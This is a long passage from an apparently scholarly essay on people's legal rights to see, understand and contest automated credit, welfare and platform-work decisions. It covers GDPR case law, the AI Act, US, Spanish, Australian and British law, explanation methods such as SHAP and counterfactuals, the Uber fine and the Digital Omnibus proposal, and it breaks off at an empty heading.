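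A loan applicant who finds a second lender knows no more about the first lender's rule, but she now has an alternative, which limits how much she will spend to satisfy that rule. Without an alternative, she has to meet whatever standard the first lender sets or, if the standard is secret, whatever she imagines it to be. A welfare claimant is in this position because there is no second agency to try. The second lender helps the loan applicant only if it judges her differently, and lenders that use the same credit bureau may repeat the same error.

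Slee describes how Botto Bistro, a San Francisco restaurant, asked the review site Yelp to remove it. Yelp refused, so the restaurant encouraged its customers to leave extravagant one-star reviews and tried to become the worst-rated restaurant on the site. The protest worked as a joke because the restaurant could tolerate a terrible rating, whereas a driver who did the same would lose her account.

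Slee also contrasts search engines with taxation. Google keeps its search algorithm secret partly to prevent gaming, but a secret tax system would be unacceptable, even though published tax law lets companies arrange their affairs to pay less. When critics accused Google of avoiding tax by moving $23 billion to Bermuda, it said it complied with tax law everywhere it operated. Governments tolerate a lot of gaming so that people can know what they owe and dispute a wrong bill. A claimant whose benefits depend on a scoring rule can't move money offshore as a multinational company can, but she has the same need to know the rule.

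## Explanation: what the law lets a person see and what it reveals

Suppose a lender gives applicants half a point for every €1,000 of income, takes off 10 points for every missed payment on their credit file, and lends to anyone who scores at least 10. One applicant earns €40,000 and has two missed payments on her file, so she scores 0.5 × 40 − 10 × 2 = 0 and the lender refuses her. One of the missed payments is hers, but the other belongs to a woman with the same name. With a correct file, she would have scored 10 and got the loan.

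She knows none of this when she asks the lender why it refused her. The lender could give her four different things that people call explanations.

| What she receives | What it would contain here |
|---|---|
| Data held | Her recorded income, and the date and creditor of each missed payment |
| General logic | Income adds points and missed payments subtract them |
| Reasons for this decision | Missed payments took 20 points off her score and left her below the mark |
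| Justification of the rule | Evidence that people who miss payments default more often, and a defence of the pass mark |

She would spot the mistake almost at once if she saw the data, because it would include a creditor she has never dealt with. The general logic would not reveal the error, and the reasons might only persuade her to pay more punctually. Even an excellent justification might not help her, since evidence that missed payments predict default does not show who missed this payment. The justification matters most to other people, such as the temporary worker who accepted the lender's statistics but still thought her refusal unfair.

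### The argument over the GDPR

Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require a data controller to inform people about automated decision-making when it collects their data, or soon after it obtains the data from someone else. Article 15 lets people ask for a copy of their data at any time, and the controller normally has a month to answer. Article 22 covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. For these decisions, Articles 13, 14 and 15 also require the controller to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved".

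The GDPR uses the word "explanation" only in Recital 71, which is part of the preamble and is not binding by itself. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued in 2016 that the regulation nevertheless created a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied that December that no such right existed. They pointed out that legislators had dropped explanation from the binding text during negotiations. They also distinguished between explaining how a system works in general and explaining how it reached one decision. A data controller gives the Article 13 notice before making any decision, so the notice can only describe the system. They thought Article 15 should have the same meaning because it uses the same words.

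Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed in 2017, arguing that information is meaningful only if the person can use it, above all to exercise her other rights. They also doubted that an explanation of a system can be neatly separated from an explanation of a particular decision, because someone who knows exactly how the system works and what data went into it can often work out why it decided as it did. Anybody could reproduce the refusal by the lender in the example from the formula and two numbers, but it is less clear that knowing these things would explain a decision by a model with thousands of parameters.

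### The ten-euro phone contract

The dispute ended with a case about a €10-a-month mobile phone contract in Austria. The operator refused the customer, whom the court papers call CK, because an automated assessment by the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her not creditworthy enough. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union describes what happened when she asked why.

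The Austrian data protection authority ordered the firm to explain the logic. The firm went to court, claiming that a trade secret protected it from having to say more. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that the firm had infringed Article 15, because it had told CK only one thing about its method, that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". That decision became final, but the Vienna city council, which was responsible for enforcement, declined to enforce it even though the firm had disclosed nothing further. CK then sued in the Administrative Court of Vienna, which asked the Court of Justice exactly what the firm had to tell her.

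The Vienna court also suspected that the firm had given CK false information. The information she received, including a score, showed very good credit standing, but the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not afford €10 a month.

#### What the firm had to explain

On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision was made and of its result. The data controller must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. The Court reasoned from the purpose of the right, much as Selbst and Powles had. Article 22 lets people express their point of view and contest an automated decision, and they cannot do this properly unless they understand the reasons for it.

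The Vienna court's expert thought the firm should disclose the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had given CK on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The Court of Justice instead held that a company does not satisfy Article 15 merely by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. A system's complexity does not excuse the company from explaining it.

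This part of the ruling helps both customers and companies. A company cannot explain a decision by handing the customer a complex formula, but it can cite the ruling to argue that it need not disclose the full algorithm. The objection to formulas applies only to complex ones. The lender's rule in the example is simple, so printing it would be about the clearest explanation the lender could give.

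The Court suggested that a national court might accept a statement of how much the result would have changed if the data had been different. It treated the accuracy of the data as a separate matter, since the opening words of Article 15 already entitle people to see and check their data. If the firm had sent CK one profile and the phone operator another, she had a right to see the one sent to the operator, and the firm had to explain how it had arrived at a different result.

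#### Trade secrets and the problem of checking

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data when access would reveal a business or trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR rules out this blanket exclusion because the interests must be weighed in each case. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

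The expert had also proposed that the firm let CK test whether the explanation was true by giving her a list of scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Court did not give her a right to such a list. Where checking requires other people's data, the firm gives the information to the authority or court, which balances the competing interests to decide how much of it she sees. This protects the other customers, but she may have to rely on an official to find out whether the firm has described its rule honestly. CK could point to a glaring contradiction, whereas somebody who receives a false but plausible explanation has no obvious reason to complain.

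According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court does not decide the underlying dispute, which went back to Vienna, but its interpretation binds other national courts facing the same issue. By then more than five years had passed since the Austrian decision in CK's favour.

### Article 86 of the AI Act and its missing date

Article 15's right to an explanation depends on Article 22, so an organisation can try to avoid it by having an employee approve each decision. Article 86 of the AI Act covers more of these cases because it applies when an organisation takes a decision "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III, even if a human takes the last step. The list includes systems for recruitment, managing workers, assessing creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, and deciding on public benefits. The decision must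 have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

Article 86 has considerable exceptions. It excludes systems for critical infrastructure, can be restricted by other EU or national law, and applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Credit systems that detect fraud are not on the list. The Act's preamble also excludes software that only executes rules written entirely by humans, so Robodebt's averaging would probably not count as AI.

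It is unclear when the right under Article 86 begins. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed many duties because technical standards and national supervision were late. It did not change Article 86 or postpone it by name, and the Act's general application date under the amended *Article 113* is still 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk now start on 2 December 2027.

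A lawyer for a refused applicant could argue that Article 86 applies without the classification rules because it refers directly to the list in Annex III. The amended Article 111 makes this argument difficult. If a high-risk system is already in service before the classification rules start, the Act applies to its operator only if the system's design changes significantly from that date on. Every system that refuses people today is already in service, so it seems unlikely that anyone can rely on Article 86 before December 2027. A company that keeps an old system unchanged may stay exempt for longer, but for systems intended for public authorities, the deadline to comply is 2 August 2030.

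### Borrowers and workers in Europe

Borrowers do not have to wait that long. From 20 November 2026, under the new Consumer Credit Directive, someone whose creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing can ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) cites the legal scholar Łukasz Górski's point that automated processing need only be "involved" for this right to apply, whereas the GDPR right requires a decision based "solely" on it. The GDPR requirement is less strict than it looks, because the Court of Justice held in a 2023 case about Schufa that a credit bureau's score can be the automated decision if the lender gives it a determining role.

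The EU's Platform Work Directive requires platforms to explain to workers the decisions that automated systems take or support, and to give written reasons when they restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. The driver whose recorded rating stuck at 4.5 would be entitled to learn that her rating was the reason for the decision, but the platform could not tell her about a bias it had not detected.

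Spain has gone further for employees in general. Its labour ministry, the Ministerio de Trabajo y Economía Social (2026), presented Royal Decree 723/2026 as a measure against precarious work and a way to give people the essential facts about a job from the start. *Spain forces employers to tell staff about workplace algorithms* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the decree has been in force since 5 October 2026 and generally covers employment lasting more than four weeks. Employers must tell each worker in writing that they use automated decision systems. If a system influences pay, hours, tasks, promotion, place of work or dismissal, they must also explain its guidelines, criteria and operating rules. New employees receive this information before they start. Existing employees can ask for it, and the employer has 30 working days to reply. Employers can't just refer workers to a statute or collective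 agreement for this information, as they can for some other working conditions.

This is an unusually strong right to know the system's general logic. The duty applies even when no decision has gone badly, so a worker can learn the rule before it harms her. But a worker who loses shifts would learn how the system allocates them, not necessarily why she lost hers. And since the decree concerns employment relationships, it seems to offer little to applicants whom the software rejects.

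In 2016, France gave people a more detailed right to an explanation from public bodies. When an authority bases a decision about someone on an algorithm, that person can ask for the data used and their source, the parameters and weights applied in their case, the operations the algorithm performed, and how much it contributed to the decision. Such a right would have let people who received Robodebt notices see that their income had been averaged.

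### The United States and Australia

For decades, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B have required American lenders that refuse an application to state the specific principal reasons, or to tell the applicant that she can ask for them. A lender cannot just say that she failed to reach a qualifying score. A typical reason is that her card balances are too high compared with her credit limits. The official commentary suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help her.

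The reasons a lender gives must be the real ones. If the age of the applicant's car lowered her score, the lender must say so, even if she can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, and may write "length of residence" without adding that it was too short.

A second statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, fills part of this gap. If the lender relied on a credit report to refuse the application, it must name the bureau that supplied the report and tell the applicant that she has 60 days to request a free copy and can dispute it. The applicant with two recorded missed payments would learn that missed payments were a principal reason for the refusal, and could then check the report to see whether they were hers. This would help her more than a sophisticated explanation of the lender's model. But the Act covers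 only some kinds of decision, and would not help a cleaner whose platform had closed her account over her rating.

California's new rules cover employment, housing, education and health care as well as lending. From 1 January 2027, a business that uses automated technology for a significant decision must give notice beforehand and, on request, explain the purpose, the logic and the outcome for that person, including how it used the system's output. The rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. An employer is exempt if somebody who understands the output reviews it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. The rules do not cover public agencies, and the underlying privacy statute exempts much of the data that banks and credit bureaus hold. Businesses may also leave out trade secrets, whereas in the EU a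 company that claims secrecy must submit the information to an authority or court.

Australia's duty, which starts on 10 December 2026, is weaker. Organisations covered by the Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies what kinds of decisions that could significantly affect people they make using computer programs, and what kinds of personal information those programs use. The duty also covers programs that do something substantially and directly related to a decision that a person then makes. It does not require organisations to explain individual decisions to the people affected. Centrelink could have complied by disclosing that it used tax records to identify overpayments, without mentioning averaging.

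| Law | Data held | General logic | Reasons for this decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Yes | Yes, for decisions under Article 22 | Yes, for decisions under Article 22 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | No | The AI system's role | The main elements |
| US credit law | The credit report | No | The principal reasons |
| California's rules | Under the general privacy statute | Yes | The outcome and how the business used the output |
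| Spain's decree | No | Yes | No |
| Australia's new duty | Only the kinds of data | Only the kinds of decision | No |

None of these laws makes the decision-maker justify its rule to the person it refuses. The applicant in the example may learn that a missed payment lowers her score by 10 points, but not why it is 10 rather than 5. A court hearing a discrimination claim may demand a justification, but she has to bring the claim first.

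### Dividing the blame between factors

The reasons for a refusal are easy to find when a score is made of two numbers. But many models combine hundreds of factors in ways that even their developers cannot follow, so companies use separate methods to produce reasons. One family of methods, feature attribution, divides the difference between a person's score and a comparison score among the factors the model used.

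For a score that simply adds up weighted factors, the contribution of factor i is

wᵢ × (xᵢ − bᵢ)

where wᵢ is the factor's weight, xᵢ the person's value and bᵢ the value in the comparison case, known as the baseline. A popular method called SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, extends this to complicated models. It introduces the factors one at a time, records how much each changes the prediction, and averages the results over every possible order. For a simple sum, with the average applicant as the baseline, it gives the same answer as the formula.

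The answer depends on which baseline the lender chooses. The commentary to Regulation B allows a lender to compare a refused applicant with all applicants, or with those who scored at or just above the pass mark. Suppose all applicants earn €80,000 on average, those who only just passed average €40,000, and both groups average one missed payment.

| Baseline | Contribution of income | Contribution of missed payments |
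|---|---|---|
| All applicants | −20 | −10 |
| Applicants who only just passed | 0 | −10 |

The applicant's income is her main problem under the first comparison but not a problem under the second. Both results are correct, and the lender may use either method. But the first would lead her to think about her salary, while the second would lead her to the part of the file that contains the mistake.

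### The smallest change that would have worked

The alternative that the Court of Justice hinted at is a counterfactual explanation, which tells the person what would have had to be different for the decision to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell popularised the idea in a 2018 paper, *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. The method looks for an alternative set of data x′ that is as close as possible to the real record x and would pass:

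minimise d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≥ 10

Here f is the scoring rule and d measures the size of the change. The applicant has two simple ways to reach 10. If she earned €60,000, her score would be 30 − 20 = 10. If she had one fewer missed payment, it would be 20 − 10 = 10.

Which change is smaller depends on how d compares euros with missed payments, and facts about the applicant don't determine that comparison. If €10,000 of income and one missed payment each count as one unit, the change in missed payments is smaller. If €30,000 counts as one unit instead, the rise in income is smaller. The lender can also report several counterfactuals and let the applicant choose.

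Counterfactuals are short, they need no mathematics, and a company can produce them without disclosing its model. The last advantage is weaker for simple rules. If the applicant receives both counterfactuals and guesses that the score is a weighted sum, she can infer that the lender treats one missed payment like €20,000 of income. Since someone with one missed payment needs €40,000, she can work out the entire rule, which requires an income of €20,000 plus another €20,000 for each missed payment. A model with dozens of factors would take many more counterfactuals to recover, but this risk of disclosure explains why companies worry about how many they provide.

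Counterfactual explanations can also help applicants game the score. In the strategic classification model, an applicant looks for the easiest change to her data that gets her accepted. If d measures how hard each change is for her, the counterfactual method finds that change for her. For the lender whose score responded to cosmetic credit cards, the smallest change might well be to open some cards.

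#### When a counterfactual offers recourse

Recourse is a change the person could make to get a different decision next time. A counterfactual does not always provide it. "Have one fewer missed payment" describes a different past, so the applicant can only wait for the entry to expire or show that it is wrong. "Earn €60,000" is possible in principle but would take a 50 per cent pay rise.

Even a feasible change may fail. For example, the lender could raise its pass mark while the applicant is looking for a better job. If the lender also counted time with the current employer, the new job would raise her income but reset that time, and a counterfactual that changed only income would not account for this. The lender could promise to honour the old rule for a year, but it would then bear the risk of the rule becoming inaccurate.

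In this case recourse would also let the error stand. If she managed to earn €60,000, she would get the loan, but the extra €20,000 would make up for her namesake's missed payment. The lender's records would show a customer who had followed its advice and succeeded. The driver who had to give service worth 4.8 to earn a rating of 4.6 was making up for an error in the same way.

### Whether an explanation can show that a decision was wrong

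Both kinds of explanation for the applicant are accurate. Missed payments lowered her score by 20 points, and with one fewer she would have got the loan. Neither explanation reveals that one of the missed payments belongs to someone else.

Feature attribution and counterfactual methods calculate an explanation from the scoring rule f and the recorded data x, sometimes with a baseline taken from other people's records. They do not use the applicant's true history. Another applicant with the same income who really had missed two payments would have the same x and receive the same explanation. No one could use that explanation to distinguish the two women, just as the platform could not use its ratings to determine which of two drivers was giving the better service.

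The same goes for mistakes in the rule. If a programmer typed 10 where the lender's analysts intended 5, the explanation would accurately report a penalty of 10 for each missed payment. To tell whether the decision is wrong, someone has to compare it with something outside the calculation, such as a bank statement, the analysts' instructions, later repayments or the law.

Research published in 2026 reaches similar conclusions. SmarterArticles describes work by three researchers in Germany showing that a person cannot use the most popular explanation methods to find out whether the decision about her was wrong, because of how those methods work mathematically. It also describes a systematic review in which Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber found that most of the academic literature meant to connect explainable AI with the law fails to do so. Górski goes furthest and calls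 technical explanations a "regulatory fiction".

Górski's phrase seems too strong as a general verdict, because a reason such as "missed payments" can be true and useful. It fits better when a company offers the output of one of these methods as all that a person needs to contest a decision. Robodebt shows how such an output could mislead. The simplified rule in the earlier illustration ignored the first $100 of income a fortnight. Under that rule, a correct counterfactual would have been that the woman would owe nothing if she had earned no more than $2,600 that year instead of $26,000, which would have suggested that the problem was her income. One sentence about the general logic, saying that the agency had divided her annual income by 26, would have shown her what had gone wrong.

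A person needs to see the data to spot a false record and the logic to spot a wrong inference. Neither is enough to expose a poor proxy, which takes a separate measure of what the proxy stands for. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued in 2017 that people with a complaint usually want action more than an explanation, and that auditors who examine a system's inputs and outputs from outside could often achieve more than explanations do.

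#### The case for explanations

Defenders of these methods can reply that an explanation need only tell a person where to look for an error, not prove one by itself. A credit file may contain a hundred entries, most of which made no difference to the decision. An applicant who learns that missed payments decided her case knows to check those entries, and may remember that she missed only one payment. The Court of Justice likewise treated the explanation as something a person needs before she can contest a decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed counterfactuals partly to give people grounds to contest a decision, and partly to help them understand it and get a better one in future.

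An explanation sometimes comes close to proving that a decision was unlawful, because the law supplies a standard from outside the system for judging it. If an explanation shows that a lender's system rejected a woman's application but would have accepted the same application from a man, that is strong evidence of unlawful discrimination. Discrimination is easier to hide when the system uses a substitute for sex, such as gaps in employment for childcare, because changing only the recorded sex might then not change the decision.

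The reply is persuasive as long as the person receives the data along with the reasons. If the lender writes, "One fewer missed payment would have changed the result," the applicant has little to check, because she doesn't know how many it counted. The lender could instead write, "We counted two missed payments, one to your phone company in March and one to a furniture shop in July." This takes hardly any more effort and reveals nothing about the lender's weights, but it lets her spot an error, because she has never had an account at the furniture shop. Under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the explanation and the data fall under different parts of Article 15, so she would be wise to ask for both.

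## Contestation: what the law lets a person challenge

Suppose the applicant asks for both, and learns that the lender counted a missed payment to a furniture shop where she has never had an account. She now knows the lender made a mistake, but she still has no loan. To get one, she needs contestation, a challenge that the lender must consider and that can change the outcome.

Several other remedies resemble contestation but don't serve the same purpose. If a lender refuses someone a small loan because of a false entry in her data, correcting the entry may not oblige the lender to decide again. Opting out of automated decisions usually helps only if she does it beforehand. If she complains to a regulator, the regulator may fine the lender or order it to change its practices, perhaps years later, and she may still have no loan. She can also sue, but few people would risk the cost over a small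 loan.

### Five kinds of objection

The applicant could object to five different things.

| What she challenges | Her objection | What would help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The facts | The missed payment to the furniture shop was someone else's | The shop's records |
| The inference | She missed the phone bill because she was in hospital, so it doesn't show that she is unreliable | Evidence of her stay, and a judgment about what it means |
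| The application of the rule | The lender's own rule ignores bills under €20, and hers was for €10 | The rule and the bill |
| The rule | Ten points is too many to lose for one missed payment | Repayment data, and a view about what is fair |
| The use of automation | A person should make this decision | The law on when software may decide |

Lawmakers have generally given people more power to challenge the facts used in a decision than the rule applied to them. One reason is that a false entry concerns one file, and the lender can often check it easily. Changing the rule, for example by cutting the penalty from 10 points to 5, would require the lender to lend to other people it now refuses, and it can argue that it is entitled to choose its own risks.

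But correct facts are little help to someone who objects to how those facts are used. People with Robodebt notices had to challenge an inference, and the driver whose passengers give her low ratings because of her accent has to challenge the rule that treats star ratings as a measure of her service.

### Correcting a record under the GDPR

Article 16 of the GDPR lets people have inaccurate data about them corrected without undue delay and incomplete data completed, if necessary by adding a statement of their own. The data controller normally has a month to respond, or up to three if the request is complex. While the controller checks a disputed entry, the person can use Article 18 to stop it from using the data for most purposes. The controller must pass any correction on to everyone who received the inaccurate data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

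Article 16 works well for the furniture shop's entry but less well for opinions and predictions, as the Court of Justice of the European Union showed in 2017 in *Nowak*. An Irish trainee accountant who had failed an exam wanted to see his script. The Court held that his answers and the examiner's comments were personal data, but that he could not use the right of correction to change his wrong answers. The data would be inaccurate if, for example, someone had mixed up two candidates' scripts.

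A borrower can probably use Article 16 of the GDPR to correct her file if a lender has put somebody else's score in it. But if she objects to her own score, such as an 18 per cent risk of default, the lender will reply that it is an accurate record of what its model calculated. Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in 2019 that data protection law gives people little control over what organisations infer about them, and proposed a separate "right to reasonable inferences".

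### When software may decide alone

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still let software decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented.

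Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. When a statute authorises the decision, the GDPR requires suitable safeguards but leaves their content to that statute. A welfare claimant may therefore have weaker rights under Article 22 than a borrower, although she can usually appeal under administrative law.

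Article 22 does not limit the objections a person can raise to a decision, so the applicant could raise any of her five. But it does not specify how the lender must judge them. If she argues that 10 points is too many, an employee could confirm that the penalty is 10 points and reject her challenge. Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban pointed out in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) that the GDPR creates a right to contest decisions but specifies very little about what that right involves.

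Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so if an employee genuinely considers the case before the lender refuses, the applicant loses the right to contest the decision under it. This is reasonable if the employee would have noticed the mistake about the furniture shop, but she may see only the same incorrect file the system used.

Newer EU laws cover some of these cases. Under the Consumer Credit Directive, if a credit assessment involved automated processing, the applicant can ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. The Platform Work Directive requires a human to decide whether to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. The worker can ask for a review, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or compensate the worker. Article 86 of the AI Act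 gives people only a right to an explanation.

### SCHUFA: when a score is already a decision

Article 22 is hard to apply when one company calculates the score and another acts on it. A German woman, called OQ in the court papers, was refused a loan after the credit bureau Schufa gave the lender a poor score for her. She asked Schufa to show her the data it held on her and delete entries she thought were false. Schufa told her the score and described its method in general terms, but kept secret how it weighted the data. It said it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

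If that were right, she would have had nobody useful to ask. The lender had made a decision but did not know how Schufa had calculated the score, and Schufa, which did know, had supposedly not made a decision.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice rejected this division in case C-634/21. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders refused almost every consumer loan application from people with a poor score. The Court of Justice also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if the person has not objected.

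The ruling does not cover a score that the lender treats as one consideration among many, and an applicant can rarely tell how much weight the lender gave it. If she successfully contests her score, Schufa, the credit bureau, can change it, but only the lender can grant the loan.

The Court also left the German judges to decide whether a German statute on credit scoring provided a valid exception to the prohibition. Schufa had no contract with OQ, so it needed an exception that didn't depend on one, and the statute was the obvious candidate. The judges had already expressed serious doubts that the statute was compatible with the GDPR.

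### The Uber fine

The best-known enforcement of Article 22 began with drivers who had lost access to their Uber accounts. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights association, complained to the CNIL, France's data protection authority, on behalf of 171 drivers. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the complaint, which the association expanded in 2021, also covered the information Uber gave drivers and the transfer of their data outside the EU.

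The Dutch data protection authority handled the complaints because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. In December 2023 it fined Uber €10 million for failing to inform drivers, and in July 2024 it fined the company €290 million over the data transfers. It ruled on the automated deactivations last and fined Uber €824,990,000.

Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, published by Reuters on 21 August 2026, reported that the decision was dated 17 August, and the authority confirmed it later that day. The fine was the second-largest under the GDPR, after the €1.2 billion that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023.

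#### What Uber's software did

The decision concerns events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems temporarily suspended drivers flagged for fraud, for example for appearing to take needless detours to raise the fare or to accept trips without meaning to complete them. The authority found that Uber also automatically suspended drivers with low customer ratings and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low.

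The CNIL describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in the decisions to block drivers' accounts. These decisions affected drivers significantly because a driver with a blocked account can't earn anything through Uber. The European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, adds that Uber breached Article 13 by telling drivers too little about the automation. Uber has since stopped the violations.

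#### Uber's objections

Uber disputes several of these findings. It says it never automated permanent deactivations, and that its policies include human review and let drivers dispute suspensions. It also says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief.

Its claim about permanent deactivations directly contradicts the authority's finding, so the courts may have to establish whether a person or software closed those accounts. Its argument about brief suspensions is weaker. Article 22 doesn't exempt them, and a driver who depends on each week's fares may miss a rent payment because of one.

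Uber also calls the fine disproportionate, because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. The fine comes to about €6.5 million per driver. But the count of 126 covers one year out of five and leaves out everyone Uber suspended for suspected fraud. The authority calculated the fine as a fraction of Uber's turnover in 2025. A fine based only on the drivers' losses might have cost Uber less than hiring people to review the decisions.

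Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. Sterling notes that companies often get such fines reduced or reversed after years of appeals.

Even if Uber loses, the fine won't replace any driver's lost earnings. The Swiss group PersonalData.io, which helped the French drivers seek data about the decisions, is preparing a class action for compensation. The violations found concern how Uber made its decisions and what it told drivers, so a driver who took a detour to avoid a closed road would still need to challenge the accusation of fraud herself.

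### The proposal to rewrite these rights

The French drivers used data requests to find out how Uber's algorithms affected their work. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed limiting such requests and relaxing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data laws. The *Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* (2025) presents these changes as technical amendments that will make compliance cheaper.

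#### Access requests

Article 12 of the GDPR lets a data controller charge for a request, or refuse it, if the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. The Commission wants to let controllers also refuse a request under Article 15, the right to see one's data, if the person "abuses" the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". The preamble would make it easier for controllers to prove that a request was excessive, and would treat very broad requests as excessive.

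The preamble describes real abuses, such as people who request their data hoping for a refusal so that they can demand compensation, or who offer to withdraw the request for a payment. But a driver who wants her data to get her account back also has a purpose beyond data protection. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a German patient could have a free copy of his dental records even though he wanted them for a possible claim against his dentist. A company could use the Commission's wording to argue that such requests are now abusive.

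EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, warns that the change would weaken a central tool for uncovering unlawful processing and discrimination. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study that also concludes the proposal would weaken employees' data rights.

#### Article 22

The Commission would replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a statement that such decisions are lawful on the grounds that are now exceptions to that right. The new wording could matter because, under the present text, an organisation has to justify relying on an exception, and judges tend to read exceptions narrowly.

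The change to the contract exception matters more. At present, the applicant can argue that an automated refusal is not "necessary" for a loan contract because an employee could have assessed her. The proposal would remove that argument by applying the exception "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". She could still ask for human intervention and contest the result.

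EDRi fears that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention reduced to a formality. Whether human intervention becomes a formality depends on how companies carry out reviews, which the proposal does not change.

#### What the governments did to it

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, revised the proposal several times. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed signs that an early compromise had dropped the change to Article 22. The Council's draft of 21 May, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), brought the change back in another form.

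| | GDPR now | Commission's proposal | Council draft of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point of Article 22 | A right not to be subject to solely automated decisions | Such decisions are lawful on listed grounds | The right again, with exceptions |
| If a human could make the decision | The person can argue that automation isn't necessary for the contract | Automation may still count as necessary | Automation may still count as necessary |
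| Extra ground for refusing access to data | None | Using the right for purposes other than data protection | An abusive intention that the data controller can demonstrate |

The May draft would protect the driver better than the Commission's version, because wanting to get her account back is hardly an abusive intention. It also fixes a drafting mistake. The GDPR grants the rights to human intervention and contestation by reference to exceptions listed in the second paragraph of Article 22. The Commission moved those exceptions to the first paragraph without updating the reference, whereas the May draft restates the rights in full. However, its preamble gives another example of abuse, a request intended to adversely affect a judicial procedure. A company facing a lawsuit might try to apply this to an opponent who is only gathering evidence.

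The governments' ambassadors agreed a negotiating mandate on 21 October 2026 (document 14756/26). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. The mandate replaces the May draft, so the draft's wording on Articles 12 and 22 reflects earlier bargaining rather than the governments' final position. White (*EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*) lists the mandate's main GDPR points as keeping the definition of personal data, setting standards for disguising people's identities in data, and adding safeguards for biometric checks and AI training. Her summary does not mention Article 22.

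#### Where Parliament stands

Talks cannot begin until the European Parliament has its own position, which Rudl says it should reach in February. MLex reports in *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) that a joint draft from two parliamentary committees, published in June, largely kept the safeguards for automated decisions an earlier draft proposed.

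Parliament as a whole may not follow the committees. Its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the privacy parts of the package. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the campaign group noyb rated 248 amendments from the centre-right EPP group as weakening privacy. People keep their present rights under Articles 12, 15 and 22 until Parliament and the Council agree on a text and it takes effect.

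### Britain keeps the challenge and drops most of the ban

The United Kingdom has already gone further than the Commission proposes. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. An organisation with a lawful reason to use people's data can now generally let software make significant decisions about them. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health information.

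Under British law, an organisation that makes a significant decision about a person without meaningful human involvement must tell her about it and let her respond, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. These safeguards apply even when a statute authorises the decision, so in this respect British law gives a welfare claimant more than Article 22 of the EU's GDPR guarantees.

The applicant could therefore still contest her refusal in Britain, but usually not on the ground that software had made it. This suits someone whose file contains an obvious error. It is worse for people who never learn enough to challenge a decision, because a ban protects them even if they do nothing. The Act also lets ministers define meaningful human involvement by regulation, so a future government could change how many decisions the safeguards cover.

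Since June 2026, organisations have also had to give people a way to complain about how their data is used, and to acknowledge each complaint within 30 days. Acknowledging a complaint is much less than reconsidering a decision, but the complaints process gives people who don't know which right to invoke a place to start.

### Disputing a credit report in the United States

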